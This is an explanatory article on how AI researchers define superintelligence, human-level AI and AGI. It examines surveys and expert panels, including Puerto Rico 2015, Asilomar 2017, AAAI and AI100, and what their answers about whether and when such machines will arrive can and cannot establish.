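# What AI researchers have said about whether and when machine superintelligence will arrive

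## What do "possible", "human-level" and "superintelligence" mean in these debates?

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical machine whose ability would far exceed that of the best humans in virtually every field of thought. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether anyone could build one and how long it would take. Pollsters have collected their opinions since 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. A 2023 survey drew answers from 2,778 researchers. Conference panels have also discussed the subject, and the best known were in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in 2017.

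*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, concludes that differing definitions explain much of the apparent dispute over dates. But people who share a definition and look at the same data still come to very different conclusions. Until the terms are clear, we can't tell whether a particular disagreement is about definitions or something else.

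### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. He left open whether it would be conscious and whether it would be a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his 2014 wording, an intellect that "greatly exceeds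 the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

Neither wording quantifies "greatly". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines superintelligence as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also defines an intermediate level that people tend to skip, AI+, as a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. A machine that only slightly surpassed the best human would be AI+ but still far from superintelligence.

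The idea that the climb might be quick goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough". Chalmers omits that condition when he quotes the passage, though Connolly, Althaus and Skipper keep it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

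Writers now use "intelligence explosion" for any feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces much stronger AI in a short time. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, includes a question about a version in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and within five years technological progress becomes more than ten times faster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the survey's 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds.

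Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster without thinking better. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work, and machines take over as the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so in theory speed becomes infinite within four years. Physical limits would stop this well before then, as Chalmers says, though he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

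None of this is part of the definition of superintelligence, which would also fit one that arrived after a century of slow, ordinary research.

### What counts as human-level

Most survey questions about dates concern machines roughly as able as a person, rather than superintelligence. To ask for a date, pollsters have to define "roughly as able as a person", and they have defined it in different ways.

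Müller and Bostrom, who ran their survey in 2012 and 2013, coined the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for the purpose. They wanted to steer clear of terms like "singularity" that would tie the questionnaire to a particular camp, and they had noticed that "human-level" put people off. Their HLMI is a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". (One expert wrote back unable to say what a typical human is, but eventually agreed to answer.)

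The ESPAI kept the term HLMI but defined it differently, saying it arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told respondents to think "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself the advantage, such as being accepted on a jury.

Müller and Bostrom require a machine that can do most professions to a typical human's standard, while the ESPAI requires machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A highly capable machine that costs more per hour than the person it would replace can therefore meet Müller and Bostrom's definition and fail the ESPAI's. Read literally, the ESPAI's definition is looser in one respect. It refers to machines in the plural, so a collection of specialised devices would qualify, whereas Müller and Bostrom require one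 machine that can do most jobs.

The ESPAI also asks about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Respondents have given FAOL a very different date from the point at which machines beat humans at every task, although the two look like the same event. As Grace and colleagues note, occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat humans at every task should also beat them at every occupation.

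It is easy to slip here. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, which the survey's instruction about feasibility flatly contradicts. Elsewhere they attach Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to the ESPAI's figures. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and the human researchers checked it.)

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the term most people use, broadly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but it has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", measures it with the kinds of tests psychologists give people, and excludes physical skill. By contrast, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*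 (2025) lists a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must go into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee.

Definitions of AGI vary so much that the same system can meet one and fail another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under one family, failed under three, and could not be settled under the economic one without data on how much labour AI was replacing. The exact tally deserves little weight because it is one author's own scoring, but views in public debate also vary widely. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) mentions both commentators who think AGI will never come and Anthropic's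 president, Daniela Amodei, who has suggested that a kind of AGI may already be here. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for dropping the term altogether, on the grounds that human intelligence isn't general either.

### One machine, several verdicts

A machine might do every kind of office work, from tax law to software to scientific theory, better and more cheaply than any person, yet be unable to fix a leaking pipe because it has no hands. It is unclear whether such a machine would count as human-level.

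| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Depends | "Most" professions could mean two things |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | No | Fixing a pipe is a task |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | No | Plumbing is an occupation |
| AGI, *A Definition of AGI* | Yes | Physical skill doesn't count |
| AGI, Wozniak's coffee test | No | The machine can't pick up a cup |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom | Yes, if its lead is large enough | The definition concerns intellect only |

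Whether a machine can do most human work depends on whether we count professions or workers. Suppose an economy has 100 professions, and the 60 done at a desk employ 40% of all workers. A machine that could do only the desk jobs could do most professions, but not most people's jobs. Müller and Bostrom admitted in hindsight that it might have been better to say which they meant.

In the bottom row, the office machine could be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense without being "high-level" in the ESPAI's, so the milestones don't have to come in the order their names suggest. The gap would plausibly be short, because a superintelligence could presumably help design the hands it lacks, and the ESPAI's definition requires only that the machines could be built. But that is a prediction about robotics, and it doesn't follow from the definitions.

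*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that abilities will arrive so unevenly that AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. It also warns that a system could threaten national security while people still refuse to call it AGI.

### Four senses of "possible"

When a scientist says that superintelligence is possible, the scientist may mean any of four things.

The weakest sense of "possible" is logical possibility, which means that the idea of superintelligence contains no contradiction. Nearly everyone grants this, but a person can consistently deny it. Chalmers concedes that his argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Someone who rejects that assumption will say that "far more intelligent than a human" has no definite meaning and so doesn't describe anything that could be possible.

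Physical possibility also requires that no law of nature stand in the way. The infinite speed-up described above involves no contradiction, but physics rules it out. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, argues that superintelligence is physically possible. A brain is made of quarks and electrons arranged to work as a computer, according to the page, and no physical law forbids a more intelligent arrangement. The same page calls it a myth that anyone knows superhuman AI will arrive this century.

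Something is technically possible with known methods if engineers could build it using existing techniques, given enough money and computing power. The ESPAI's questions about individual tasks use a strict version of this definition, in which a task is "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it in under a year, whether or not the lab would want to.

Whether anyone is likely to build a superintelligence depends on what people do as well as on what is technically possible. Chalmers qualifies each step of his argument with the phrase "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could set technology back a long way, or governments could decide that a superintelligence was a bad idea and stop the research. Bostrom similarly argues that studies of what is physically feasible show at best what will happen if people want it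 to, but not when.

Someone can consistently answer yes to some of these questions and no to others, as Chalmers did in 2010. He thought that physics left plenty of room for intelligence above the human brain's, but that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, which is a no on known methods. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Someone else might hold that today's methods are sufficient but that governments will ban the attempt. A newspaper could report either person as believing that superintelligence is possible, or as doubting it.

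### Whether, when, and how soon after

People disagree about three separate questions: whether superintelligence is possible, when human-level AI will arrive, and how soon superintelligence would follow. An answer to one settles very little about the others. Someone may be certain that superintelligence is possible but have no idea which century it will arrive in, or may expect human-level AI in ten years but think that progress beyond it will be slow and difficult.

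Surveys ask about superintelligence by having respondents suppose that human-level AI already exists. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it would then be, within two years and within thirty, that some machine "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". This is looser than Bostrom's own definition, which covers virtually all domains. The equivalent ESPAI question is about AI that is vastly better than humans across all professions. Respondents can answer these questions even if they expect human-level AI in 2500, or never.

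"When" is also ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from the date people widely use it and the date it visibly changes the economy. American factories took two to four decades to get clear productivity gains from electricity, although software spreads much faster than wiring. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The ESPAI's questions about human-level AI concern only capability.

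Forecasters call such a date a "timeline", and it is usually the year by which they give a 50% chance of arrival. It is one point on a probability curve, which shows the chance that the machine will have arrived by each year. Suppose a researcher gives human-level AI a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2120. (These figures are invented, as are those in the next paragraph.) The curve through these points never falls, but it may level off below 100% if the researcher thinks the machine might never come. Its median is 2060, where it reaches 50%. The researcher thinks the machine is as likely as not to arrive by then, but doesn't necessarily expect it in that particular year. Two people can share that median while one is nearly sure the machine will arrive in the 2050s or 2060s and the other thinks it could arrive at any time from next year to 2300.

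"Median" also describes groups. If five people answer 2035, 2040, 2050, 2070 and 3000, the median is the middle answer, 2050. The mean, or average, is 2239, which is far from all five answers. Müller and Bostrom explain that the mean is always skewed towards later dates, because a forecast can't be in the past but can be very far in the future. Survey reports mostly quote medians for this reason.

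### Why anyone asks for opinions

No accepted theory lets researchers date advances in AI the way astronomers can date an eclipse a century ahead. But researchers can calculate parts of the forecast. Bostrom estimated in 1998 that matching the human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that supercomputers would reach that range between 2004 and 2024 if their speed kept doubling every twelve to eighteen months. A fast enough computer would still need the right software, which Chalmers thought was a bigger obstacle than hardware.

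Fuller models disagree widely. Grace and colleagues list median dates from 2052, for a model that bases its estimate of the computing power needed on biology, to later than the year 3000, for one that counts the insights still missing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that it is also unclear how to tell how far AI systems are from human cognitive abilities. So people ask the researchers, who know the technology and have watched it change. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that nobody has an established method for making such judgments well.

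## What did the panels at Puerto Rico in 2015 and Asilomar in 2017 say?

At Asilomar, on the Californian coast, nine panelists were asked on 7 January 2017 whether superintelligence was possible, and all nine said yes. It's easy to confuse this panel with an earlier one in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 4 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute organised both, calling the earlier one "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" and the later one "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?". Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn spoke at both. (The Institute held a third conference in 2019, back in Puerto Rico, which doesn't help.)

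A video of the Asilomar panel is public. Only slides and recollections remain from the San Juan session, so a quotation attributed to "the Puerto Rico panel" probably comes from Asilomar.

### San Juan, January 2015

Roughly 70 people met at a hotel for a long weekend. The Future of Life Institute invited no reporters and afterwards wouldn't give out a complete list of names, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Institute's booklet of biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), includes machine-learning professors, DeepMind's founders, economists, a moral psychologist, a hedge-fund partner and members of Google's policy staff. Tallinn, the Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge provided the money and organisational support.

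The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) listed "will it happen, and if so, when?" for the morning of 4 January, in a session on human-level AI with talks by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. The afternoon session covered what would come next, with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk. The panelists included Shane Legg of DeepMind, the roboticist Murray Shanahan, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The session's title included "science or fiction", but the printed questions began with "if an intelligence explosion happens" and went on to likely outcomes and how to contain the resulting machine.

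The conference's organisers used a stricter version of the Chatham House Rule. The rule normally lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't say who said it, but here nobody could share a talk or statement without the speaker's permission. Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn released their slides for the afternoon session. Musk didn't, and the discussion stayed private.

Selman gave his own view to Popular Science shortly afterwards. He wouldn't rule out runaway AI, but he thought that people new to the field underestimated how quickly problems get harder as they grow. In many problems the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each added variable doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables. An AI that kept improving its own hardware might therefore gain much less than Good's idea of an intelligence explosion suggests.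 Selman said that mainstream researchers expected computers to match humans in some aspects of intelligence in 10 or 20 years. He thought it much less clear that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and suspected that the barriers there might be fundamental.

### The poll with two medians

In a poll at the San Juan conference, AI researchers gave the date by which they thought human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. On its page about AI myths, the Future of Life Institute reports that the median answer was 2045 and that some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more.

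The Institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, helped organise both conferences. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes the same poll in almost the same words but gives the median as 2055.

Neither text explains the difference, gives the number of respondents, or says what definition of "human-level" the respondents had in mind. One of the dates may be a misprint. But both could also be correct medians from the same poll, because leaving out a few answers can shift the median of a small and widely scattered group. Suppose nine people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2055, 2070, 2100, 2200 and 2500 (invented figures). The median is 2055. If someone excludes the two people with the latest dates because they don't seem to be AI researchers, the median of the remaining seven is 2045.

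It is best to give both dates when citing the poll. The discrepancy doesn't affect the spread of answers, which ranged from decades to centuries even among people who had accepted an invitation to an AI safety conference.

### The questions at Asilomar

The Asilomar panel, like the one in San Juan, had a printed question about consequences. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, gives it as "If we succeed in building human-level AGI, then what are likely outcomes?" The panelists were also asked what they would like to happen. Their famous answers about whether superintelligence is possible came from a warm-up, in which the moderator, Tegmark, asked quick questions to be answered with "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". The warm-up took three minutes according to Pepping (2017), in *AI SUPERINTELLIGENCE*, which leaves less than seven seconds per answer on average if nine people answered even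 three questions.

All nine panelists said that superintelligence is possible. The fullest written account, Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*, lists some assumptions behind this answer, including that processing power has no physical limit. It doesn't attribute that assumption to any panelist, and one of them, David Chalmers, had rejected it in 2010. Their answer requires only that the limits on processing power be well above the human brain's level.

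When asked whether superintelligence will actually happen, six of the nine panelists simply said yes. Bostrom said "probably", Musk answered with a joke, and Sam Harris added the caveat that a catastrophe or some other world-changing event could prevent it.

| Panelist | Work in 2017 | "Will it happen?" | Ties to the organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher, Oxford | "Probably" | Held a grant |
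| David Chalmers | Philosopher, New York University | Yes | None listed |
| Sam Harris | Author with a neuroscience degree | Yes, barring a catastrophe | None listed |
| Demis Hassabis | Founder of DeepMind | Yes | 2015 organising committee |
| Ray Kurzweil | Director of engineering, Google | Yes | None listed |
| Elon Musk | Tesla and SpaceX | A joke | Sponsor |
| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist, Berkeley | Yes | Both organising committees; held a grant |
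| Bart Selman | Computer scientist, Cornell | Yes | Both organising committees; held a grant |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype | Yes | Co-founder of the Institute; sponsor |

We can't rank these people by confidence from their answers. In 2010 Chalmers put the odds of human-level AI this century at only somewhat better than even, and in 2017 he said that superintelligence would happen. He may have become more confident, or been thinking of a longer period, or just meant "more likely than not" by "yes". In that last case Bostrom's "probably" could express as much confidence as Chalmers's "yes", or more. We also can't tell from Selman's "yes" whether he still had the doubts about runaway AI that he had described two years earlier.

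**Would you like it to happen?** The press accounts, including the Marketing AI Institute's, don't give a tally of answers to this question, but they report parts of the longer discussion, in which the panelists mostly attached conditions. Big Think quotes Musk as saying that humanity was heading for either superintelligence or the end of civilisation, and should work out what kind of world with superintelligence it would want to live in. He said a good future would require a much faster connection between brain and computer, and that AI would have to be available to everyone, because a small group that controlled it could become dictators.

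Harris saw a strong reason to want more intelligence, since people still die of diseases that humans aren't clever enough to cure. But he objected to taking comfort in the idea that superintelligence might be 50 or 100 years away, because nobody knows whether that is long enough to learn how to build it safely. Kurzweil preferred a slow transition. According to 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017), he also warned that a perfectly safe machine could still turn out badly if the political system around it failed.

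The panel disagreed about how long it would take to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. The Marketing AI Institute reports that several panelists expected it to take years and others only days. Musk said that once AI matched the smartest and most inventive human, it might need only days to become smarter than all of humanity combined. 33rd Square reports that everyone except Musk said years, and that Musk was playing to the crowd. So it isn't clear whether anyone besides Musk expected it to take days, or how serious Musk was.

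Two panelists gave reasons to doubt that the question has a precise answer. Selman expected machines to pass human level in some areas well before others, which would leave no single moment to start counting from. Kurzweil pointed out that people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it, as happened with chess. He expected a long argument over whether AGI had arrived, and thought AGI would have been around for a few years by the time the argument ended.

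### How the press reported it

*Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (The Next Web, November 2017) said that the panel had been unanimous, which is right about whether superintelligence is possible. The article also said that every member answered "yes" when asked whether superintelligence was likely, which is not quite right, given Bostrom's "probably" and Musk's joke. The error is partly in how the article worded the question. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Tegmark asked whether superintelligence would actually happen, and someone who answers "probably" to that would presumably answer "yes" if asked whether it was likely.

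The bigger mistake is The Next Web's conclusion that there no longer seemed to be a debate about whether computers would become more intelligent than humans, only about when. In an August 2017 interview, seven months after moderating the panel, Tegmark himself said that the world's leading AI researchers "totally disagree" about when superhuman AI will arrive, if it ever does (Davey 2017, *Transcript*). Some of them thought that it would take hundreds of years or never happen.

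Other writers confused when superintelligence would arrive with how long it would take to follow human-level AI. Big Think wrote that most of the panel thought superintelligence was only a matter of time, and that predictions ranged from days to years. A reader could easily take this to mean that superintelligence was days or years away in 2017. The Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* went further, claiming that all the panelists agreed superintelligence might be "just years or a decade away".

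The answers in the other accounts don't support this. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2100 and superintelligence in 2103 would have answered "years", and so would someone who expected them in 2020 and 2023.

### Who was in the room

The Asilomar meeting was much larger than the one in San Juan. Conn's list has more than 150 names, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Google's Larry Page and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. It was still private, as The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) noted, and the Institute posted videos only with the speakers' approval. Not all the guests were experts. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) recounts that the blogger tried to decline as completely unqualified, but the organisers replied that they wanted people from diverse fields. The blogger shared a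 car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector.

The money came from Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. Musk and Tallinn were both on the superintelligence panel, as were three people with grants from the Institute. Musk had pledged $10 million in 2015 for the Institute to give out in grants. The organisers therefore drew most of the panel from their own circle, though this doesn't mean that anyone gave an insincere answer. Bostrom, Russell and Tallinn had been interested in superintelligence for years, which is presumably why they got involved with the Institute.

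Yann LeCun of Facebook, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Andrew Ng of Baidu all came to the conference, though all three had publicly played down fears about superintelligence. None of them is named in the caption of the group photograph from San Juan. Ng had compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Future of Life Institute says that Ng does care about AI safety, but expects human-level AI later than many others do and so gives priority to nearer problems.

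The doubters spoke in other sessions. LeCun and Etzioni were on a panel that morning about whether and when human-level AI would happen and what obstacles remained. Ng had discussed automation and jobs the day before. Of the eight people on the morning panel, only Hassabis was also on the afternoon one. Earlier in the week, at a workshop for grant recipients, one panel was titled "Will we ever build human-level AI?" and another asked whether self-improving AI would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow takeoff or no takeoff, where "takeoff" means the climb from human-level AI to something far beyond it.

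### "There being no consensus"

The conference also produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines for AI research. The nineteenth, "Capability Caution", advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities because there is "no consensus" on them. This seems odd, given that a panel had just agreed unanimously that superintelligence was possible.

The principle is compatible with the panelists' answers because it describes opinion in general, while the panelists were giving their own views. A person can be sure of something while knowing that colleagues disagree. Hassabis, Kurzweil, Russell and Selman all signed the principles, as did LeCun. "Upper limits" is also a broader subject than superintelligence. Two researchers could agree that machines will be able to far surpass people but disagree about whether they could become ten times or a million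 times more capable.

But the principle is a reason not to treat the panel's answer as the settled view of the field. If everybody at Asilomar had agreed that the upper limit of AI lies far above human ability, the drafters could have written that. Instead they warned against assuming either that machines will stall at human level or that they can improve without limit. Four of the other principles concern advanced AI and its risks, including one that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, but people can support such precautions without thinking that superintelligence is likely.

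### What nine answers can establish

The panel disproves the claim that no serious AI researcher thinks superintelligence is possible. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Selman co-chaired a 2009 panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main American society, and Hassabis ran one of the leading laboratories.

We can't infer from the panel's nine yeses what share of AI researchers think superintelligence is possible. Even if the organisers had picked nine AI researchers at random, nine yeses would be compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with more than a quarter of the field saying no. If 72% of all researchers thought superintelligence possible, the chance of getting nine yeses would be 0.72⁹, or about 5%. Only four of the nine panellists worked mainly on AI, even counting Kurzweil. (Chalmers had worked with neural networks as a doctoral student, according to the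 Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), but was a philosopher by the time of the panel.) Four yeses out of four would be compatible with a majority saying no, since 0.47⁴ is also about 5%.

The real uncertainty is greater than these calculations suggest, because the panel wasn't a random sample. The panelists also answered aloud, in front of each other and many of their colleagues. Someone with doubts might not have wanted to be the only person to say no, particularly with just a few seconds to answer. A secret written ballot of everyone at the conference would have been much better evidence.

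Still, a different panel might well have given the same answer about possibility. The sceptics Tegmark describes in *Life 3.0* mostly disagree about timing, because they think superhuman AI is so difficult that it won't arrive for hundreds of years. Russell said in a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, that people might disagree about timelines but that "almost no one thinks that this is impossible". Much of his audience worked on AI safety, so they aren't typical either. If LeCun, Etzioni and Ng had joined the panel, all twelve might have said that superintelligence was possible, but they would probably have disagreed more about whether it would happen and how long it would take to follow human-level AI.

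## What have other panels of AI scientists concluded?

Four other panels of AI scientists spent months on written answers, while the Asilomar panelists had a few seconds for each of theirs. None of the four set out to answer exactly what Tegmark asked. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, convened two of the panels. The other two belong to Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100).

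| Panel | Convener | Members | Also on the 2009 panel | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, 2009 | Eric Horvitz, its president | 25 | | Long-term futures of AI |
| AI100, 2016 | Stanford's standing committee | 17 | 5 | AI in city life up to 2030 |
| AI100, 2021 | Stanford's standing committee | 17 | 1 | The state of AI, including progress towards general AI |
| AAAI, 2025 | Francesca Rossi, its president | 25 | 7 | 17 topics in AI research |

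The Future of Life Institute's 2019 conference in Puerto Rico, "Beneficial AGI", doesn't belong in the table because its subject was how to make AGI turn out well, which assumes that someone can build it.

### The sceptics of 2009

Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up the 2009 panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman. Under terms of reference published by AAAI, the members were to consider the "nature and timing" of possible successes in AI, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to fears that people would lose control of such machines. The terms mention Good's intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge's "singularity", a point at which powerful machine intelligence transforms the world.

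The members talked by email and phone for several months, then met on 21 and 22 February 2009, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. So there were two Asilomar panels, eight years apart, and Selman sat on both.

The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, August 2009) described "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The panel was also sceptical about a "coming singularity" and about any large-scale loss of control. One working group suggested that scientists reach out to the public to explain how unlikely these outcomes were.

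This is the strongest negative statement from any of the four panels, but it's hard to know what the members doubted. Horvitz and Selman report no vote count, so "overall" could mean that anywhere from one to ten members dissented. Some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better. The report describes it as computers one day designing computers more intelligent than themselves, which could in principle happen slowly. A member might have thought this would never happen, would happen without much of an explosion, or only that it wasn't coming soon.

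None of those opinions rules out superintelligence. They mostly concern how soon it would follow human-level AI. The interim report gives no date for human-level AI. The terms of reference listed a working group on the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances, but the corresponding group in the interim report dealt with "shorter-term challenges" such as privacy, malicious software and getting machines to explain their reasoning.

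The mood of the time probably mattered too. The organisers chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. But Horvitz and Selman stressed that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI scientists openly said they were a bit disappointed with their field's progress.

Selman described how this changed in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the San Juan conference in January 2015. He wrote that the general feeling in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside the field, were too alarmist. Five years later, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating. The main reason was that machine perception had finally started to work.

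### Stanford's hundred-year study

Barbara Grosz, the first chair of AI100's standing committee, and Peter Stone, the chair of its first study panel, had both been members of the 2009 panel. Grosz and Stone (2018) describe AI100 in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* as a project meant to assess AI and its effects on society periodically for a century. The standing committee forms a new study panel every five years to review recent progress and look ahead (AI100, 2016).

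The 2016 panel included AI researchers and scholars of law, policy and economics. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), covered eight areas, including transport, healthcare, policing and entertainment. Superintelligence was largely outside its scope, but the panel commented on it indirectly, saying it "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". AI100 (2016) put that sentence on a slide about the "rise of the machines".

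Because of the word "imminent", someone who expected a very dangerous superintelligence to arrive in 2060 could have signed that sentence in 2016.

The 2021 panel came closer to the subject of superintelligence by assessing progress toward general AI. The computer scientist Michael Littman led the panel, which also included a philosopher, a psychologist and several social scientists. In AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, the panel concluded that existing methods were still far from producing fully general systems but had made important progress. Systems had begun to learn without human labels, by filling in missing parts of sentences. They had also got better at learning several tasks without forgetting earlier ones, and at applying what they learned from one task to another. The panel singled out the transformer, the network design behind modern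 language models, as a promising tool for making AI more general.

The panel thought AI systems lacked common sense, by which the members meant the vast and mostly unconscious knowledge people have of how the world works, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to see that two situations are alike. AI systems were still "very far from human abilities" in all of these, and the panel thought they might never gain common sense or general intelligence unless they were more tightly connected to the physical world.

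That "never" is conditional, because the panel doubted whether a system that only reads text could become generally intelligent, and a robot might overcome that objection. "Very far" also describes a gap in ability, so we can infer little about timing from it without knowing how fast the field is moving. The panel didn't estimate that speed or give a date.

### The 2025 panel and its 76%

Francesca Rossi of IBM, AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, picked 24 experienced AI researchers for a much larger study. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly through monthly calls, with one full-day meeting. Their report, AAAI (2025), has 17 chapters, including one on AGI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Peter Norvig of Google contributed to that chapter from outside the panel.

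AAAI also surveyed its wider community and got 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% agreed that "scaling up current AI approaches" is "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Scaling up means training similar systems with more data and computing power. This result became far better known than anything the panel wrote.

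Probably not all 475 people answered this question. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gives the figure as "76% of 475 respondents", but people could choose which chapters' questions to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those in AAAI's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. In the chapter on ethics and safety, ten of the twelve percentages correspond to a whole number of people out of 160, so about 160 people probably answered there. If interest in the AGI questions was similar, the figure means 76% of somewhere between 150 and 260 people. They would also have chosen to answer questions about AGI, and nobody knows whether they were more or less sceptical than the rest.

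The press overstated the finding, which was that scaling is "unlikely" to be sufficient. Gizmodo wrote that it "will not be sufficient", and Landymore, writing in Futurism, called it a "dead end" (*Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*).

The question asked about only one way of reaching AGI, so even if the 76% is a fair summary of opinion, it isn't a finding that AGI is impossible or far away. In 1930 an aircraft engineer could reasonably have said that bigger propeller engines were unlikely to break the sound barrier, but a rocket plane broke it in 1947. Someone who thinks AGI needs one more good idea would give the same answer whether they expected that idea next year or next century.

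Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, the older tradition in which programs apply explicit rules of logic. People who believe that will naturally doubt that scaling neural networks is enough. Stuart Russell, a member of the panel, told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him (reported by Landymore). At Asilomar eight years earlier, he had answered that superintelligence would happen.

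"Unlikely" also leaves room for a substantial probability. To use invented figures, if everyone in the 76% meant a 15% chance and everyone else meant 60%, the average would be about a 26% chance that a method already in use would be enough by itself.

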